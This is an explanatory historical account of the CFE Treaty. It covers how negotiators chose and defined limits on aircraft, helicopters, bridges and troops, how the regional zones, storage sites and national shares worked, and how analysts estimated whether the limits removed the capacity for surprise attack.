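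Attack helicopters can fly over obstacles and destroy tanks or strongpoints ahead of an advance. The treaty defines an attack helicopter as one that can fire guided weapons and has an integrated system for aiming them. It does not limit "combat support helicopters", which have only guns and unguided rockets. A country could move a multi-purpose helicopter into that group by following an agreed procedure to remove its ability to use guided weapons. The Soviet Union obtained an exemption for 100 Mi-24 helicopters equipped for reconnaissance or for testing for chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

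Bush had also wanted to limit transport helicopters. The treaty does not limit unarmed ones, although an attacker can use them to land troops behind the defender's line. The helicopter limit therefore depends more on the weapons a helicopter carries than on its usefulness in an attack.

### The dispute over combat aircraft

Aircraft were almost left out of the treaty. Strike aircraft help an offensive by bombing airfields, headquarters and reserves, while fighters protect the advancing columns. Fighters can also protect a defender's troops and cities from bombing.

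NATO wanted to define combat aircraft by capability, so that any plane able to deliver weapons would count. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred to define them by mission. They wanted to exclude interceptors and combat planes used for training, because neither kind supported ground forces. They also wanted to exclude planes in naval units, since the talks did not cover navies.

In July 1989 Grinevsky told reporters that including interceptors was "totally at odds" with the idea of limiting offensive weapons. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, summarized NATO's position: "If it's combat-capable, it's a combat aircraft." NATO argued that a ground crew could turn an interceptor into a bomber within hours.

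Grinevsky was right that an interceptor usually contributes less to an offensive than a bomber does. But an air force can change a plane's mission by giving an order, and an inspector sees only the plane and what it can carry. NATO's negotiators feared that any exemption by mission would let countries legally keep attack aircraft outside the treaty's limits.

The Soviet Union had transferred 500 land-based aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty therefore should not cover them. NATO's negotiators replied that a fighter with naval insignia painted on its tail could still take part in an offensive on land. They also saw nothing to stop Moscow from transferring more planes if this transfer was accepted.

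The definition also affected the size of the cuts. In November 1988 NATO counted 3,977 combat aircraft of its own and 8,250 for the Pact. Its July 1989 ceiling of 5,700 for each side was supposed to be 15 per cent below NATO's current level and almost 60 per cent below the Pact's. Those percentages imply that NATO now counted about 6,700 aircraft of its own and some 14,000 for the Pact. NATO's own figures rose so much in eight months that the broader definition must explain most of the increase.

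According to FAS, the Pact had an advantage of more than 2,000 land-based combat aircraft, which the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to preserve. Soviet negotiators said NATO could build more planes if it wanted equality. NATO wanted a common ceiling that would force the Soviet Union to give up thousands of aircraft, which the Soviet High Command would not accept.

In February 1990, NATO offered a partial concession: a ceiling of 4,700 combat aircraft, with a separate allowance of 500 interceptors. The proposal excluded planes meant mainly for training but counted medium bombers and land-based naval aircraft. The allowance reflected the Soviet distinction between interceptors and other combat aircraft, but it was too small to cover most of the Pact's interceptors.

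By September 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, was publicly suggesting that aircraft might have to wait for a later agreement. Baker and Shevardnadze met in New York late that month and by early October had agreed to limit any one country to 5,150 aircraft. FAS describes this figure as the Soviet High Command's minimum. On 15 October the negotiators in Vienna agreed on a limit of 6,800 aircraft for each alliance.

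The treaty was supposed to hold each country to about a third of the weapons in the area, which for aircraft meant some 4,500. The agreed limit for aircraft was nearly 38 per cent. The other 21 states had no practical use for an exception of that size, so it was in effect a concession to Moscow. If the Soviet Union used its full allowance, its five remaining allies would have to share 1,650 planes.

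The negotiators could not settle the dispute over naval planes within the treaty, so they dealt with it in a political declaration, which is not legally binding. It allowed each alliance 430 land-based naval aircraft on top of the 6,800, with no more than 400 for any one country. The Soviet Union thus kept most of the 500 planes it had transferred to its navy, but it could not move an unlimited number there.

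The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft was close to NATO's. It covered planes armed and equipped to attack targets, along with reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions of the same models. It included interceptors but excluded basic trainers. Countries could convert a limited number of combat-capable trainers into unarmed ones.

The compromise kept most of NATO's definition but gave Moscow a higher ceiling. It did little to make air forces more defensive, because interceptors and bombers count equally under the final ceiling. A country could replace its interceptors with bombers, one for one, and still comply. The Soviet approach would have capped bombers more tightly, but NATO would have had to trust that interceptors would not be given other roles.

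### A limit on bridges

The treaty's clearest limit on a component that enables attack is its limit on *armoured vehicle-launched bridges*, which need not carry any weapon. These armoured vehicles carry a folded bridge, lay it across a gap and pick it up again after other vehicles have crossed. According to the State Department's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, they speed up a large offensive by letting an attacker cross streams and gullies quickly. The commentary says the limit's main purpose was "to limit the potential for surprise attack". Defenders can use these vehicles in a counterattack, but they need them and other river-crossing equipment less than attackers do.

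Each alliance could have 740 of these bridges in active units, or about one for every 22 tanks if it also had its full allowance of 16,500 tanks in active units. It could own more bridges but had to keep them in declared, fenced depots called designated permanent storage sites. A country had to give 42 days' notice before taking bridges out and return them within 42 days, and an alliance could have no more than 50 out at a time. A small separate allowance let countries take bridges out for maintenance and repair without notice.

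An army that wanted many more bridges for an offensive would therefore have had to break the rules, which would have warned the other side. The treaty made an exception for floods and other disasters that damaged permanent bridges. A country could then remove bridges from storage immediately, as long as it told the other members at the same time.

The rule on bridges was weaker than the limits on the five main categories. It did not cap the total number of bridges, and bridges were not treaty-limited equipment. Countries did not have to declare individual maximums for them, so if an alliance exceeded 740 bridges, no particular member would be legally responsible. The State Department's explanation was that bridges were less important than the five main categories.

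The definition also covered only armoured vehicles with a built-in launching mechanism, so it left out the floating bridges that armies assemble to cross wide rivers. Gorbachev's December 1988 promise to withdraw river-crossing units had been broader in that respect, though no treaty bound him to it.

### Why the troop limits disappeared

Bush's May 1989 proposal had brought troop limits back into the talks, but only for American and Soviet soldiers stationed abroad. Grinevsky complained that the proposal ignored the British, French and Canadian forces in West Germany. In January 1990, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, Bush lowered the proposed ceiling to 195,000 troops for each side in Central and Eastern Europe, according to the White House.

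The limit on American and Soviet troops then lost much of its purpose, because Soviet troops were leaving Czechoslovakia and Hungary and Germany was about to unite. On 9 September Baker said that the effort to set the limit had been "overtaken by events".

A wider limit on every country's soldiers still faced the counting problem that had caused the earlier troop talks to fail. The negotiators had not agreed whether to count reservists, naval infantry or soldiers in transit. American negotiators thought counting weapons would be difficult, but counting people might become impossible while armies were reorganising, shrinking or expanding quickly.

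The states postponed limits on troop numbers. In a declaration that accompanied the treaty, they promised not to increase their peacetime forces while they negotiated further. Germany separately pledged to keep no more than 370,000 military personnel, which reassured its neighbours about the effects of unification. In July 1992, 29 states declared national limits on their troops in the Concluding Act of the Negotiations on Personnel Strength.

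### What the treaty never limited

An armoured offensive uses enormous amounts of fuel and ammunition and needs thousands of lorries to deliver them. The treaty limits none of these. A cap on forward stocks might have restricted an attack more directly than a cap on tanks, since a tank without fuel cannot advance. But stocks change constantly, and inspectors would have had trouble telling military fuel and lorries from civilian ones. A defender also needs ammunition, possibly in large amounts from the first day. These are likely reasons for the omission, though neither the treaty nor the American commentary discusses it.

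Tactical missiles were easier to count. At the Moscow seminar in 1988, Jonathan Dean, a former American ambassador to the troop talks, presented a plan to reduce six categories of weapon, including surface-to-surface missiles, according to Defense & Disarmament Alternatives (1989). By the Pact's own figures, it had more launchers for such missiles than NATO, so NATO might have gained from limiting them.

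Negotiators probably left missiles out because of their connection with nuclear weapons. Many missile launchers could fire nuclear warheads, and Bush insisted that talks on short-range nuclear forces wait until the two sides had agreed on conventional cuts and begun to carry them out. The artillery category included rocket launchers of 100 millimetres or more but had no separate limit for longer-range missiles.

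The treaty also did not limit anti-tank missiles or air-defence systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, NATO's count in November 1988 gave the Pact 44,200 anti-tank weapons to NATO's 18,240, and 24,400 air-defence systems to NATO's 10,109. If NATO had only wanted to reduce every category in which it was behind, it would have put these on its list. Leaving them out allowed both sides to keep weapons that help to stop tanks and aircraft.

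### Five tests for choosing what to limit

These choices suggest five tests for whether a weapon is worth limiting. Governments stated some of them openly, and the rest are inferences from which weapons they included and left out.

NATO openly considered whether a weapon was needed for attack. Its May 1989 policy paper, included in the United Nations' *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989), called for "concentration on the most offensive equipment". Two years later the White House described the treaty as limiting, in particular, "equipment necessary to conduct offensive operations". Tanks, artillery and mobile bridges meet this criterion, but fuel and lorries do too, so it cannot explain the final list by itself.

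The test of whether a weapon was *less needed for defence* was more contentious. The Soviet Union argued that interceptors were defensive and should be exempt, but NATO refused. Neither side's 1989 proposals included anti-tank or air-defence weapons, which suggests that both saw some value in leaving defensive weapons alone. Tanks pass the test only in part, because NATO needed them to counterattack. This helps explain why the negotiators reduced tanks to equal levels rather than trying to ban them.

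NATO's policy paper also required that limits be verifiable, which in practice meant that the weapons had to be countable. Soldiers proved too hard to count in the 1970s and again in 1990. Aircraft could be counted across the whole area covered by the treaty, but not within smaller regions. The State Department explained that planes and helicopters move too easily for inspectors to check regional limits, so the treaty has none for them.

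NATO's negotiators argued in the aircraft dispute that a limited weapon should be hard to disguise as something else, although they did not state this as a general rule for choosing categories. The treaty's counting rules follow the same reasoning. They exempt weapons used only for research, for example, but only in numbers that fit the country's normal practice. In the State Department's illustration, a country that had always kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly claim 500. The country that wanted the exemption had to prove that it qualified.

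The last test, that a weapon be *slow to replace*, is mostly an inference. When a reporter asked Bush why the surplus equipment had to be destroyed, he said he wanted "verified reductions that last". NATO also warned in its policy paper against attempts to regain an advantage by shifting resources to other kinds of weapon. Neither statement was a rule for choosing categories, but destroying a weapon achieves little if its owner can quickly build another. A government can recall demobilised soldiers within weeks, but factories need years to replace thousands of tanks. The treaty's limits depended on that delay, because the treaty did not limit production and exempted tanks still being manufactured.

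## Limiting where weapons stood and how ready they were: zones, storage and national shares

Equal totals would not have prevented a surprise attack. Suppose each alliance had its limit of 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and the defender spread its tanks across bases from Portugal to Norway. An attacker who moved 15,000 tanks to the German border would heavily outnumber the defender there while staying within its limit. The defender's other tanks would be of little use if the attack succeeded before they arrived.

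The treaty also limited where ground weapons could stand and how many could be ready for use. Articles IV and V set sub-ceilings for regions and for active units, and Article X set rules for storing the rest. Article VI limited how many weapons any one country could own. These limits would take effect 40 months after the treaty entered into force, once the countries had finished destroying their surplus weapons.

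### Rival plans for the centre of Europe

When the talks opened in March 1989, the Warsaw Pact proposed zones with fewer weapons along the borders between the two alliances, Archie Hamilton told Parliament (Hansard, *Security zones*, 1989). If neither side kept many tanks near the border, an attacker would have to bring more forward before striking, and the defender might see them coming.

NATO objected that such zones would give its members different levels of security. Part of West Germany would have been inside the thinly armed strip, while Spain would have been far behind it. NATO's planners also needed forces close to the border to defend West Germany without first giving up part of it. The alliance wanted a series of sub-ceilings covering the whole continent, which Hamilton said would provide equal security from the Atlantic to the Urals.

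In May the Pact came back with a plan for "zones of contact". The plan capped troops in these zones at 1 million and set ceilings for tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and strike aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ledogar, the American negotiator, called the offer "a substantive and positive development" that needed more study.

The Pact revised its zones again in June and moved closer to NATO's approach, but geography still favoured the Soviet Union. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained why in *Inspections and Verification*, part of its 1991 report on the treaty. American forces had few other places to go in Europe, so under the Pact's zones their equipment might have had to go back across the Atlantic, while Soviet equipment could have stayed concentrated in the western Soviet Union, next to Eastern Europe.

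By the summer of 1990 Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, and the planned ceilings would let NATO keep about twice as many ground weapons in the centre as the Pact would have there. The Soviet Union now worried about this imbalance, and on 30 August it proposed much lower central limits of 4,000 to 5,000 tanks, about 6,000 armoured personnel carriers and 3,500 artillery pieces. These limits would have severely constrained NATO. The proposal also alarmed countries on the northern and southern edges of Europe, which feared that the Soviet Union would move its forces closer to them. The other countries did not accept it.

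### Three zones around Germany and one on the flanks

The negotiators settled on three zones, one inside another, with Germany at the centre. A separate flank zone covered the northern and southern edges of the area. The treaty does not name the zones, but two of them can be called the Kiev zone and the Volga zone, after Soviet military districts (regional army commands) they included. The table shows how many weapons each alliance could have in active units.

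| Zone | NATO territory | Warsaw Pact territory | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central zone | Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| Kiev zone | Central zone plus Britain, France, Italy, Denmark | Central zone plus the Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
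| Volga zone | Kiev zone plus Spain, Portugal | Kiev zone plus the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flank zone | Norway, Iceland, Greece, part of Turkey | Bulgaria, Romania and the Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| Whole area | All of the above | All of the above | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |

The three zones around Germany are nested, so weapons in a smaller zone also count toward the limits of the larger ones. An alliance with 7,500 active tanks in the central zone could have only 2,800 more in the rest of the Kiev zone. According to the State Department's commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the zones were meant "to prevent destabilizing force concentrations". The attacker with 15,000 tanks on the German border would have had twice as many as the central limit allowed in active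 units.

The Kiev district had an additional cap of 2,250 tanks, 2,500 armoured combat vehicles and 1,500 artillery pieces. This cap included weapons in storage.

The zones did not apply to aircraft and helicopters, whose movements were too hard to check. FAS also cites their range as a reason for the exemption. A plane based outside the central zone could reach the front within hours, so a regional limit would have done less to slow an air attack than a ground attack, even if it had been easy to check. Under the exemption, an alliance could lawfully base all 6,800 of its combat aircraft in the central zone. The treaty also did not limit how many aircraft and helicopters could be in active units.

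### Protecting the flanks

A limit on the centre alone could have made other parts of Europe less safe. The Soviet Union was about to bring home thousands of tanks from Germany and Eastern Europe, and without Article V it could have moved many of them to its borders with Norway and Turkey. The White House said the sub-ceilings were meant to reduce the concentration of forces in the centre and prevent a build-up on the flanks.

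The Pact divided its flank allowance among three countries. Romania had 1,375 tanks and Bulgaria 1,475, which left 1,850 for the Soviet Union, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The Soviet Union could also have 1,800 armoured vehicles and 2,775 artillery pieces in active units on the flanks. It had to spread these weapons over four military districts, from the Arctic to the Caucasus. This limit later caused one of the treaty's most serious disputes.

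The treaty generally did not allow storage sites in the flank zone, so countries could not use storage to get around the flank limits. It made two exceptions for the Soviet Union, which could store 400 tanks and 500 artillery pieces in the Odessa district, and 600 tanks, 800 armoured combat vehicles and 400 artillery pieces in the southern part of the Leningrad district.

The limits could also have prevented an alliance from helping a flank country under threat. Article V therefore let each alliance temporarily send an extra 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces to its part of the flank zone. No single country could receive more than a third of each type, which meant at most 153 tanks. The State Department says this cap was meant to constrain Soviet forces. It allowed NATO to reinforce both Norway and Turkey, but kept the Soviet Union from using the whole allowance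 on its own territory.

This exception was loosely drafted. The treaty set no time limit for a "temporary" deployment, and countries only had to announce the deployment by the time it began. The small numbers allowed under the exception limited the damage any country could do by abusing it.

### National shares

An alliance could have met its collective limits while one member owned nearly all the weapons. Article VI, known as the *sufficiency rule*, therefore limited each country to 13,300 tanks, 20,000 armoured combat vehicles, 13,700 artillery pieces, 5,150 combat aircraft and 1,500 attack helicopters. According to the State Department's commentary in *Article VI*, the rule was meant to stop any one country from acquiring "an overwhelming preponderance" of the weapons most relevant to a large surprise attack. In practice it affected only the Soviet Union, because no other country had armed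 forces that large.

In March 1990 William Waldegrave told Parliament that the West still wanted its original limit of 30 per cent of the weapons in the area (Hansard, 1990). According to *Inspections and Verification*, the Soviet Union accepted the principle but wanted 35 to 40 per cent. It raised its demand to at least 40 per cent after the Pact fell apart, arguing that its own forces now had to balance all of NATO's.

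That argument turned the Soviet Union's remaining allies against it. The Pact as a whole could have only 20,000 tanks, half the total for both alliances. With 40 per cent of that total, the Soviet Union could have taken 16,000, leaving 4,000 for Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria together. In September 1990 the East European governments sided with NATO.

The negotiators reached a compromise in New York in October. The Soviet Union got about a third of the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, which was close to NATO's position. In return, the negotiators raised the ceilings for artillery, aircraft and helicopters, so that the number Moscow considered its minimum became a smaller percentage of the total. Under NATO's first proposal for artillery, the two alliances together would have had 33,000 pieces, and the Soviet allowance of 13,700 would have been 42 per cent of them.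 The final total was 40,000, so the same Soviet allowance was 34 per cent.

Like a binding total for all of Europe, the group ceilings created a risk that one country's extra tank could put others in breach. Article VII dealt with this by requiring each alliance to divide its ceiling among its members. Each member then declared its own maximums and was responsible only for those. The Pact divided its ceiling in a treaty signed in Budapest on 3 November 1990, which allowed the Soviet Union 13,150 tanks, slightly fewer than the sufficiency rule did. NATO's members agreed on their shares informally and left 858 tanks of their ceiling unassigned.

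A country that wanted to raise its maximum had to give 90 days' notice. If its alliance's ceiling was already fully allocated, another member had to lower its own maximum by the same amount. A country could not automatically take over an ally's unused allowance. If Poland scrapped 500 tanks, for example, the Soviet Union could not add 500 without Poland's agreement. This gave the East European countries some control over the size of the Soviet army at a time when they were trying to leave the alliance.

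Countries did not have to declare a separate maximum for active units, so it could be hard to tell which member was at fault if an alliance stayed within its total limit for tanks but kept too many of them outside storage.

NATO's December 1988 plan had also included numerical limits on forces stationed abroad. The treaty replaced them with a rule that no country could station forces in another without the host's agreement. The State Department notes that this was already a principle of international law, but it mattered to governments that still had Soviet troops on their territory.

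### Moving unused allowances away from the centre

The Soviet withdrawal raised the question of whether the Soviet Union could keep more tanks at home if the Pact left part of its central allowance unused. A strict reading might have allowed it only 2,800 active tanks there, the difference between the central limit and the limit for the Kiev zone. Moscow insisted on a rule in Article IV that let an alliance use its spare central allowance in the rest of the Kiev zone. NATO then insisted on a general version for all the zones.

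Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary were together entitled to 4,000 tanks. If they kept all of these in active units at home, the Pact would still have 3,500 unused places in the central zone. The Soviet Union could add these to the 2,800 and keep 6,300 active tanks in its four western districts.

The rule did not work in the other direction, so an alliance with no tanks in Spain or around Moscow still could not have more than 7,500 active tanks in the central zone. This fits the purpose of the zones, because a tank farther from the front takes longer to join an attack, which gives the defender more time to notice it. The flank zone's limit also stayed at 4,700 however few tanks the alliance had in the centre, apart from the small allowance for temporary deployments.

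### Storage behind a fence

The zones limited weapons in active units. An alliance could have 20,000 tanks but only 16,500 in active units, so the other 3,500 had to go into designated permanent storage sites. The same applied to 2,700 of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 3,000 of the 20,000 artillery pieces. The stored share was therefore 17.5 per cent for tanks, 15 per cent for artillery and 9 per cent for armoured combat vehicles, which is lower than the roughly 20 per cent given in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991).

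NATO wanted the right to store weapons mainly because the United States kept equipment for whole units in Germany, which soldiers would fly over and collect in a crisis. The Pact at first opposed the right to store weapons in Central Europe, since NATO depended on it more. The State Department's commentary on Article X, published by the Federation of American Scientists, says NATO designed the system both to protect these American stocks and to reduce the number of weapons in active units. With fewer weapons ready for use, an army would be less able to attack by surprise.

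Article X set physical conditions for a storage site:

- It had a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment.
- It contained warehouses, garages and workshops, but no firing ranges or training areas.
- The only people stationed inside were those who guarded, ran or maintained it. Active units had to stay outside.
- Its owner declared its coordinates and the number of weapons of each type inside.

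The treaty does not define an active unit, but it counts every limited ground weapon outside these storage sites as active, even a tank in an ordinary army warehouse. A country therefore could not avoid the limits on active units by declaring some of its tanks to be in reserve, and instead had to move them to a fenced site that inspectors could find.

As with mobile bridges, a country had to give 42 days' notice before taking weapons out of storage and return them within 42 days. The notice had to state how many weapons would leave each site, where they would go and why. Weapons being rebuilt in a factory could stay out until the work was finished. An alliance could have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured combat vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out at once. Weapons taken out still counted as stored, so an army could use them in an exercise without breaking the limit on active units.

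A country could remove tanks from a storage site for repair or modification without giving notice. The limit at each site was a tenth of its tanks (rounded up to an even number) or ten tanks, whichever was fewer.

The storage rules were stricter about activity inside a storage site than about what could be located next to it. The State Department acknowledges that a country could place a site beside an active unit, so soldiers might have to walk only a short distance to reach a second set of tanks.

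The notice period could also have hampered a defender. The United States had promised to send six extra divisions to Europe within ten days of mobilising, and its reinforcement plans relied on stored equipment. Under Article X, NATO would have had to announce any removal of this equipment six weeks ahead and could have taken out only 550 tanks. Its governments would hardly have obeyed these rules once an attack had begun, but in an ambiguous crisis they would have had to choose between breaking the treaty and leaving the tanks in storage.

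### Where 20,000 tanks could stand

The zone limits add up exactly to the treaty's overall limits. The Volga zone could hold 15,300 tanks, including stored ones, and the flank zone 4,700, for a total of 20,000. In active units, the Volga zone could hold 11,800 tanks and the flank zone 4,700, for a total of 16,500.

The next table shows how an alliance could place its tanks as close to the centre as the treaty allowed. It also shows how the Pact's members could do this after the Soviet Union withdrew, if the five other countries kept all their tanks in active units at home.

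| Location | Any alliance | The five Soviet allies | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central zone, active | 7,500 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Rest of the Kiev zone, active | 2,800 | 0 | 6,300 |
| Rest of the Volga zone, active | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Flank zone, active | 4,700 | 2,850 | 1,850 |
| Storage | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |
| Total | 20,000 | 6,850 | 13,150 |

The treaty set no separate limit on storage in the central zone. An alliance could put all 3,500 of its stored tanks there, so it could legally keep as many as 11,000 tanks in the zone.

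Far fewer tanks could lawfully be outside the storage sites. An alliance could have 7,500 in active units and remove another 550 from storage after giving notice. It could also remove some for repair, depending on how many sites it had. If it divided its 3,500 stored tanks evenly among 35 sites, it could take ten from each, or 350 in all. With ten larger sites, it could take only 100. The practical maximum outside storage was therefore about 8,400 tanks, or 12 per cent more than the limit on active units.

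If the alliance wanted to attack with 12,000 tanks, it could get another 2,600 by emptying its depots in the central zone and bring 1,000 more from active units elsewhere. Any tank that left a depot without permission would count as active, so emptying the depots would break both the storage rules and the central limit. Bringing in the 1,000 tanks from outside the zone would also break the central limit.

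Crews would have to arrive at depots where only guards and maintenance staff were supposed to work, and thousands of tanks would have to pass through a few gates. Trains or transporters would have to carry the other tanks into the zone from bases in, say, France or Byelorussia. The other side could watch for these movements, and because each country had declared the location and contents of its depots, it would know where to look and how many tanks it should find.

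But the defender could not count on 42 days of warning. An attacker would be unlikely to announce its plans, so the warning would begin only when someone noticed the preparations. It would last as long as the attacker needed to crew the stored tanks and bring the others forward. If the depots were next to active units, that might take much less than six weeks. The notice rule helped mainly by making any unannounced removal suspicious, because an innocent exercise would have been announced.

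None of this would have revealed an attack by the 7,500 tanks that the Pact could keep in active units in the central zone. That limit was higher than the 6,500 Soviet tanks near the inner-German border that had worried the Heritage Foundation in 1986. The Polish, Czechoslovak and Hungarian allowances would have left room for only 3,500 active Soviet tanks in the zone, but the Pact as a whole could still have attacked with 7,500 without first breaking any limit on tanks. NATO, though, could have had the same number of active tanks there.

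## Would the limits remove the ability to attack? Estimates and objections, 1987 to 1991

The mandate of January 1989 had promised to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. James Woolsey, who led the American delegation in Vienna from November 1989, claimed less for the finished treaty. In his farewell statement to the other negotiators, *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*, he compared it to fences that the member states had built around themselves. He said that fences can break down, but that a country that fell into zeal or tyranny would not stray "as quickly or as far" as it otherwise might. Analysts in Washington had been trying since 1987 to estimate how far a Soviet army could advance.

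### What each alliance had to give up

The member states declared their weapons the day before they signed the treaty. In *Budgetary and Military Consequences of the CFE Treaty* (1991), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for the US Congress, used these declarations to calculate the cuts the treaty required. The Pact's holdings in the table are the ceiling plus the required cut.

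| | Ceiling for each alliance | Pact holdings | Pact cut | NATO holdings | NATO cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 22,757 | 3,615 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 28,197 | none |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 18,404 | 118 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,531 | none |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | under 2,000 | none | 1,685 | none |

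NATO's figures leave out the former East German army's weapons, including 2,334 tanks, which the CBO assumed Germany would destroy. NATO was 2,757 tanks above its ceiling, but its cut was 3,615 because its members had left 858 of the permitted tanks unassigned. The small cut in artillery probably has a similar cause, since NATO was already below that ceiling.

The Pact had to give up 40 per cent of its tanks and about a quarter of its artillery. Neither alliance had to give up any helicopters, and NATO could add 1,269 combat aircraft before reaching its ceiling. The limits on helicopters and combat aircraft could prevent a future build-up, but they did not reduce the forces NATO could already use in an attack.

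The Pact's tank count had fallen by even more before the treaty was signed. In November 1988 NATO counted 51,500 Pact tanks, not including those in storage. The total declared two years later was more than 18,000 lower. Gorbachev's unilateral cuts and German unification explain part of the fall, and the Soviet Union had also moved many tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

### The balance before and after the treaty

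The CBO also estimated how the balance would change in central Europe, where it expected most of the fighting in any European war. It used a US Army index that scored each model of ground weapon against others of the same type. It then weighted the types, added up each side's scores and divided the eastern total by NATO's, so a ratio above 1 favours the East. It did the same for aircraft, but used a different index and counted planes from the whole area.

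| Situation | Forces compared | Ground forces | Air forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Pact to NATO | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| After the Pact's unilateral cuts and German unification | Pact to NATO | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After the Pact dissolved | Soviet Union to NATO | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| After the treaty's cuts | Soviet Union to NATO | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After the treaty, with 100,000 American troops in Europe | Soviet Union to NATO | 0.8 | 0.8 |

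Political change brought the ground ratio down from 1.5 to about 1, and the treaty then brought it down to 0.6. But if the Pact had survived, the treaty's equal ceilings would have left the two alliances with the same number of weapons, and NATO's only advantages would have been better weapons and reinforcements from America. Either the treaty or the Pact's collapse would have produced rough parity by itself, and NATO gained its large lead because both happened.

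The treaty also made the change harder to reverse. Gorbachev had promised his cuts in a speech, so a successor could have rebuilt the army without breaking any agreement.

The CBO warned that its ratios were only a rough guide. They describe the forces available after 90 days of mobilisation, when all reinforcements have arrived but fighting has not begun. They are therefore of some use for assessing a large-scale offensive but very little for assessing a surprise attack. Limits on active units and stored weapons hardly affect the ratios, because 90 days is long enough to take every weapon out of storage.

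The scores also depended on judgement. According to The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, the Defense Department widely adopted the Army's index but gradually stopped using it officially because it was subjective. Other analysts used dynamic models, which simulate the course of the fighting. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*, a journal article published online in 2011, found high uncertainty in both methods.

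### Equal numbers and local breakthroughs

Equal forces do not guarantee a successful defence. Paul Davis directed studies of the European balance at RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. In *Analysis and the CFE Treaty* (1991), he pointed out that many wars had been fought at parity and the defender had often lost.

In an earlier RAND study, *Conventional Arms Control Revisited* (1987), James Thomson and Nanette Gantz tried to work out what kind of cuts would help NATO. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (1991), an Institute for Defense Analyses study by Biddle, Gray and colleagues, sets out the RAND study's reasoning. Thomson and Gantz assumed that an army needs about one division for every 25 kilometres of front to keep a coherent line. Only the divisions left over can replace losses or exploit a gap, so the balance between the two sides' reserves largely decides the battle.

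Biddle and colleagues illustrate this with a 750-kilometre border, which needs 30 divisions on each side. If NATO has 40 divisions and the Pact 80, the Pact leads by 2 to 1 overall but by 5 to 1 in reserves, with 50 divisions to NATO's 10. An equal cut of five divisions each would make NATO's position much worse, because the reserves would fall to 45 and 5, and the Pact's lead in reserves would grow to 9 to 1.

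Thomson and Gantz put the real ratio of reserves at roughly 4 to 1, so an agreement would help only if the Pact gave up more than four times as much as NATO. They recommended a ratio of at least 5 to 1 in combat capability. By the CBO's figures, the treaty required the Pact to destroy about 34,700 weapons and NATO about 3,700, a ratio of more than 9 to 1. For tanks alone, the ratio was only 3.6 to 1. These figures count weapons, not combat capability, but the overall cuts were lopsided enough to meet Thomson and Gantz's condition comfortably.

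Even so, no force ratio can rule out a breakthrough if the defender fights badly. In Biddle and colleagues' model, a Soviet army two-thirds the size of NATO's could still break through if NATO held a zone less than 20 kilometres deep and refused to give ground. The Allies lost quickly to a smaller attacking force in France in 1940.

### Would a thinner defence leave gaps?

NATO's greatest worry about the limits was that a smaller army might be unable to cover its front, even if the attacker's army shrank too. Military writers call the number of troops per kilometre the *force-to-space ratio*. In the 1980s many of them believed that a defence would collapse below a fixed minimum, usually put at one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres. NATO was already close to that density. According to Biddle and colleagues, this belief was the basis for the alliance's position in the CFE talks. It helps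 explain why NATO wanted ceilings only slightly below its own holdings.

French and German officers had already calculated the number of men needed per metre of front before the First World War, and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart revived the question in 1960. His own figures suggest that the minimum varied. Armies had about 20,000 men per mile in the Napoleonic Wars and 5,000 by the later years of the American Civil War. In the Second World War, one German division held about 10 miles of front in Normandy and 20 on the Eastern Front.

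Biddle and colleagues explained why a thin defence is at a disadvantage. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its forces along the whole border. The attacker can concentrate its forces, but only so many units fit on a given stretch of ground. If a 25-kilometre front has room for four attacking divisions and the defender has one division there, the attacker outnumbers it 4 to 1. If both armies shrink by half, the defender has only half a division there, but the attacker can still send four. The local ratio rises to 8 to 1, although the overall balance has not changed.

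The defender's reserves then have to reach the breach before the attacker gets through. The model assumed these reserves would start moving about four hours after the attack began, once commanders had recognised it and issued orders. A smaller attacker also has fewer units to follow the first wave and guard the sides of the corridor it has opened.

The model estimated how much ground the attacker would hold at the end, assuming that both sides used their forces as well as possible.

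| Scenario | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|
| Forces of 1988 | 72 km |
| Treaty limits, Pact intact | 31 km |
| Both sides at half the treaty limits, Pact intact | 54 km |
| Both sides at a quarter of the treaty limits, Pact intact | 52 km |
| Treaty limits, Eastern Europe neutral | 3 km |
| Both sides at a quarter of the treaty limits, Eastern Europe neutral | 8 km |
| NATO at half its limit, Soviet Union at its full limit, Eastern Europe neutral | 116 km |

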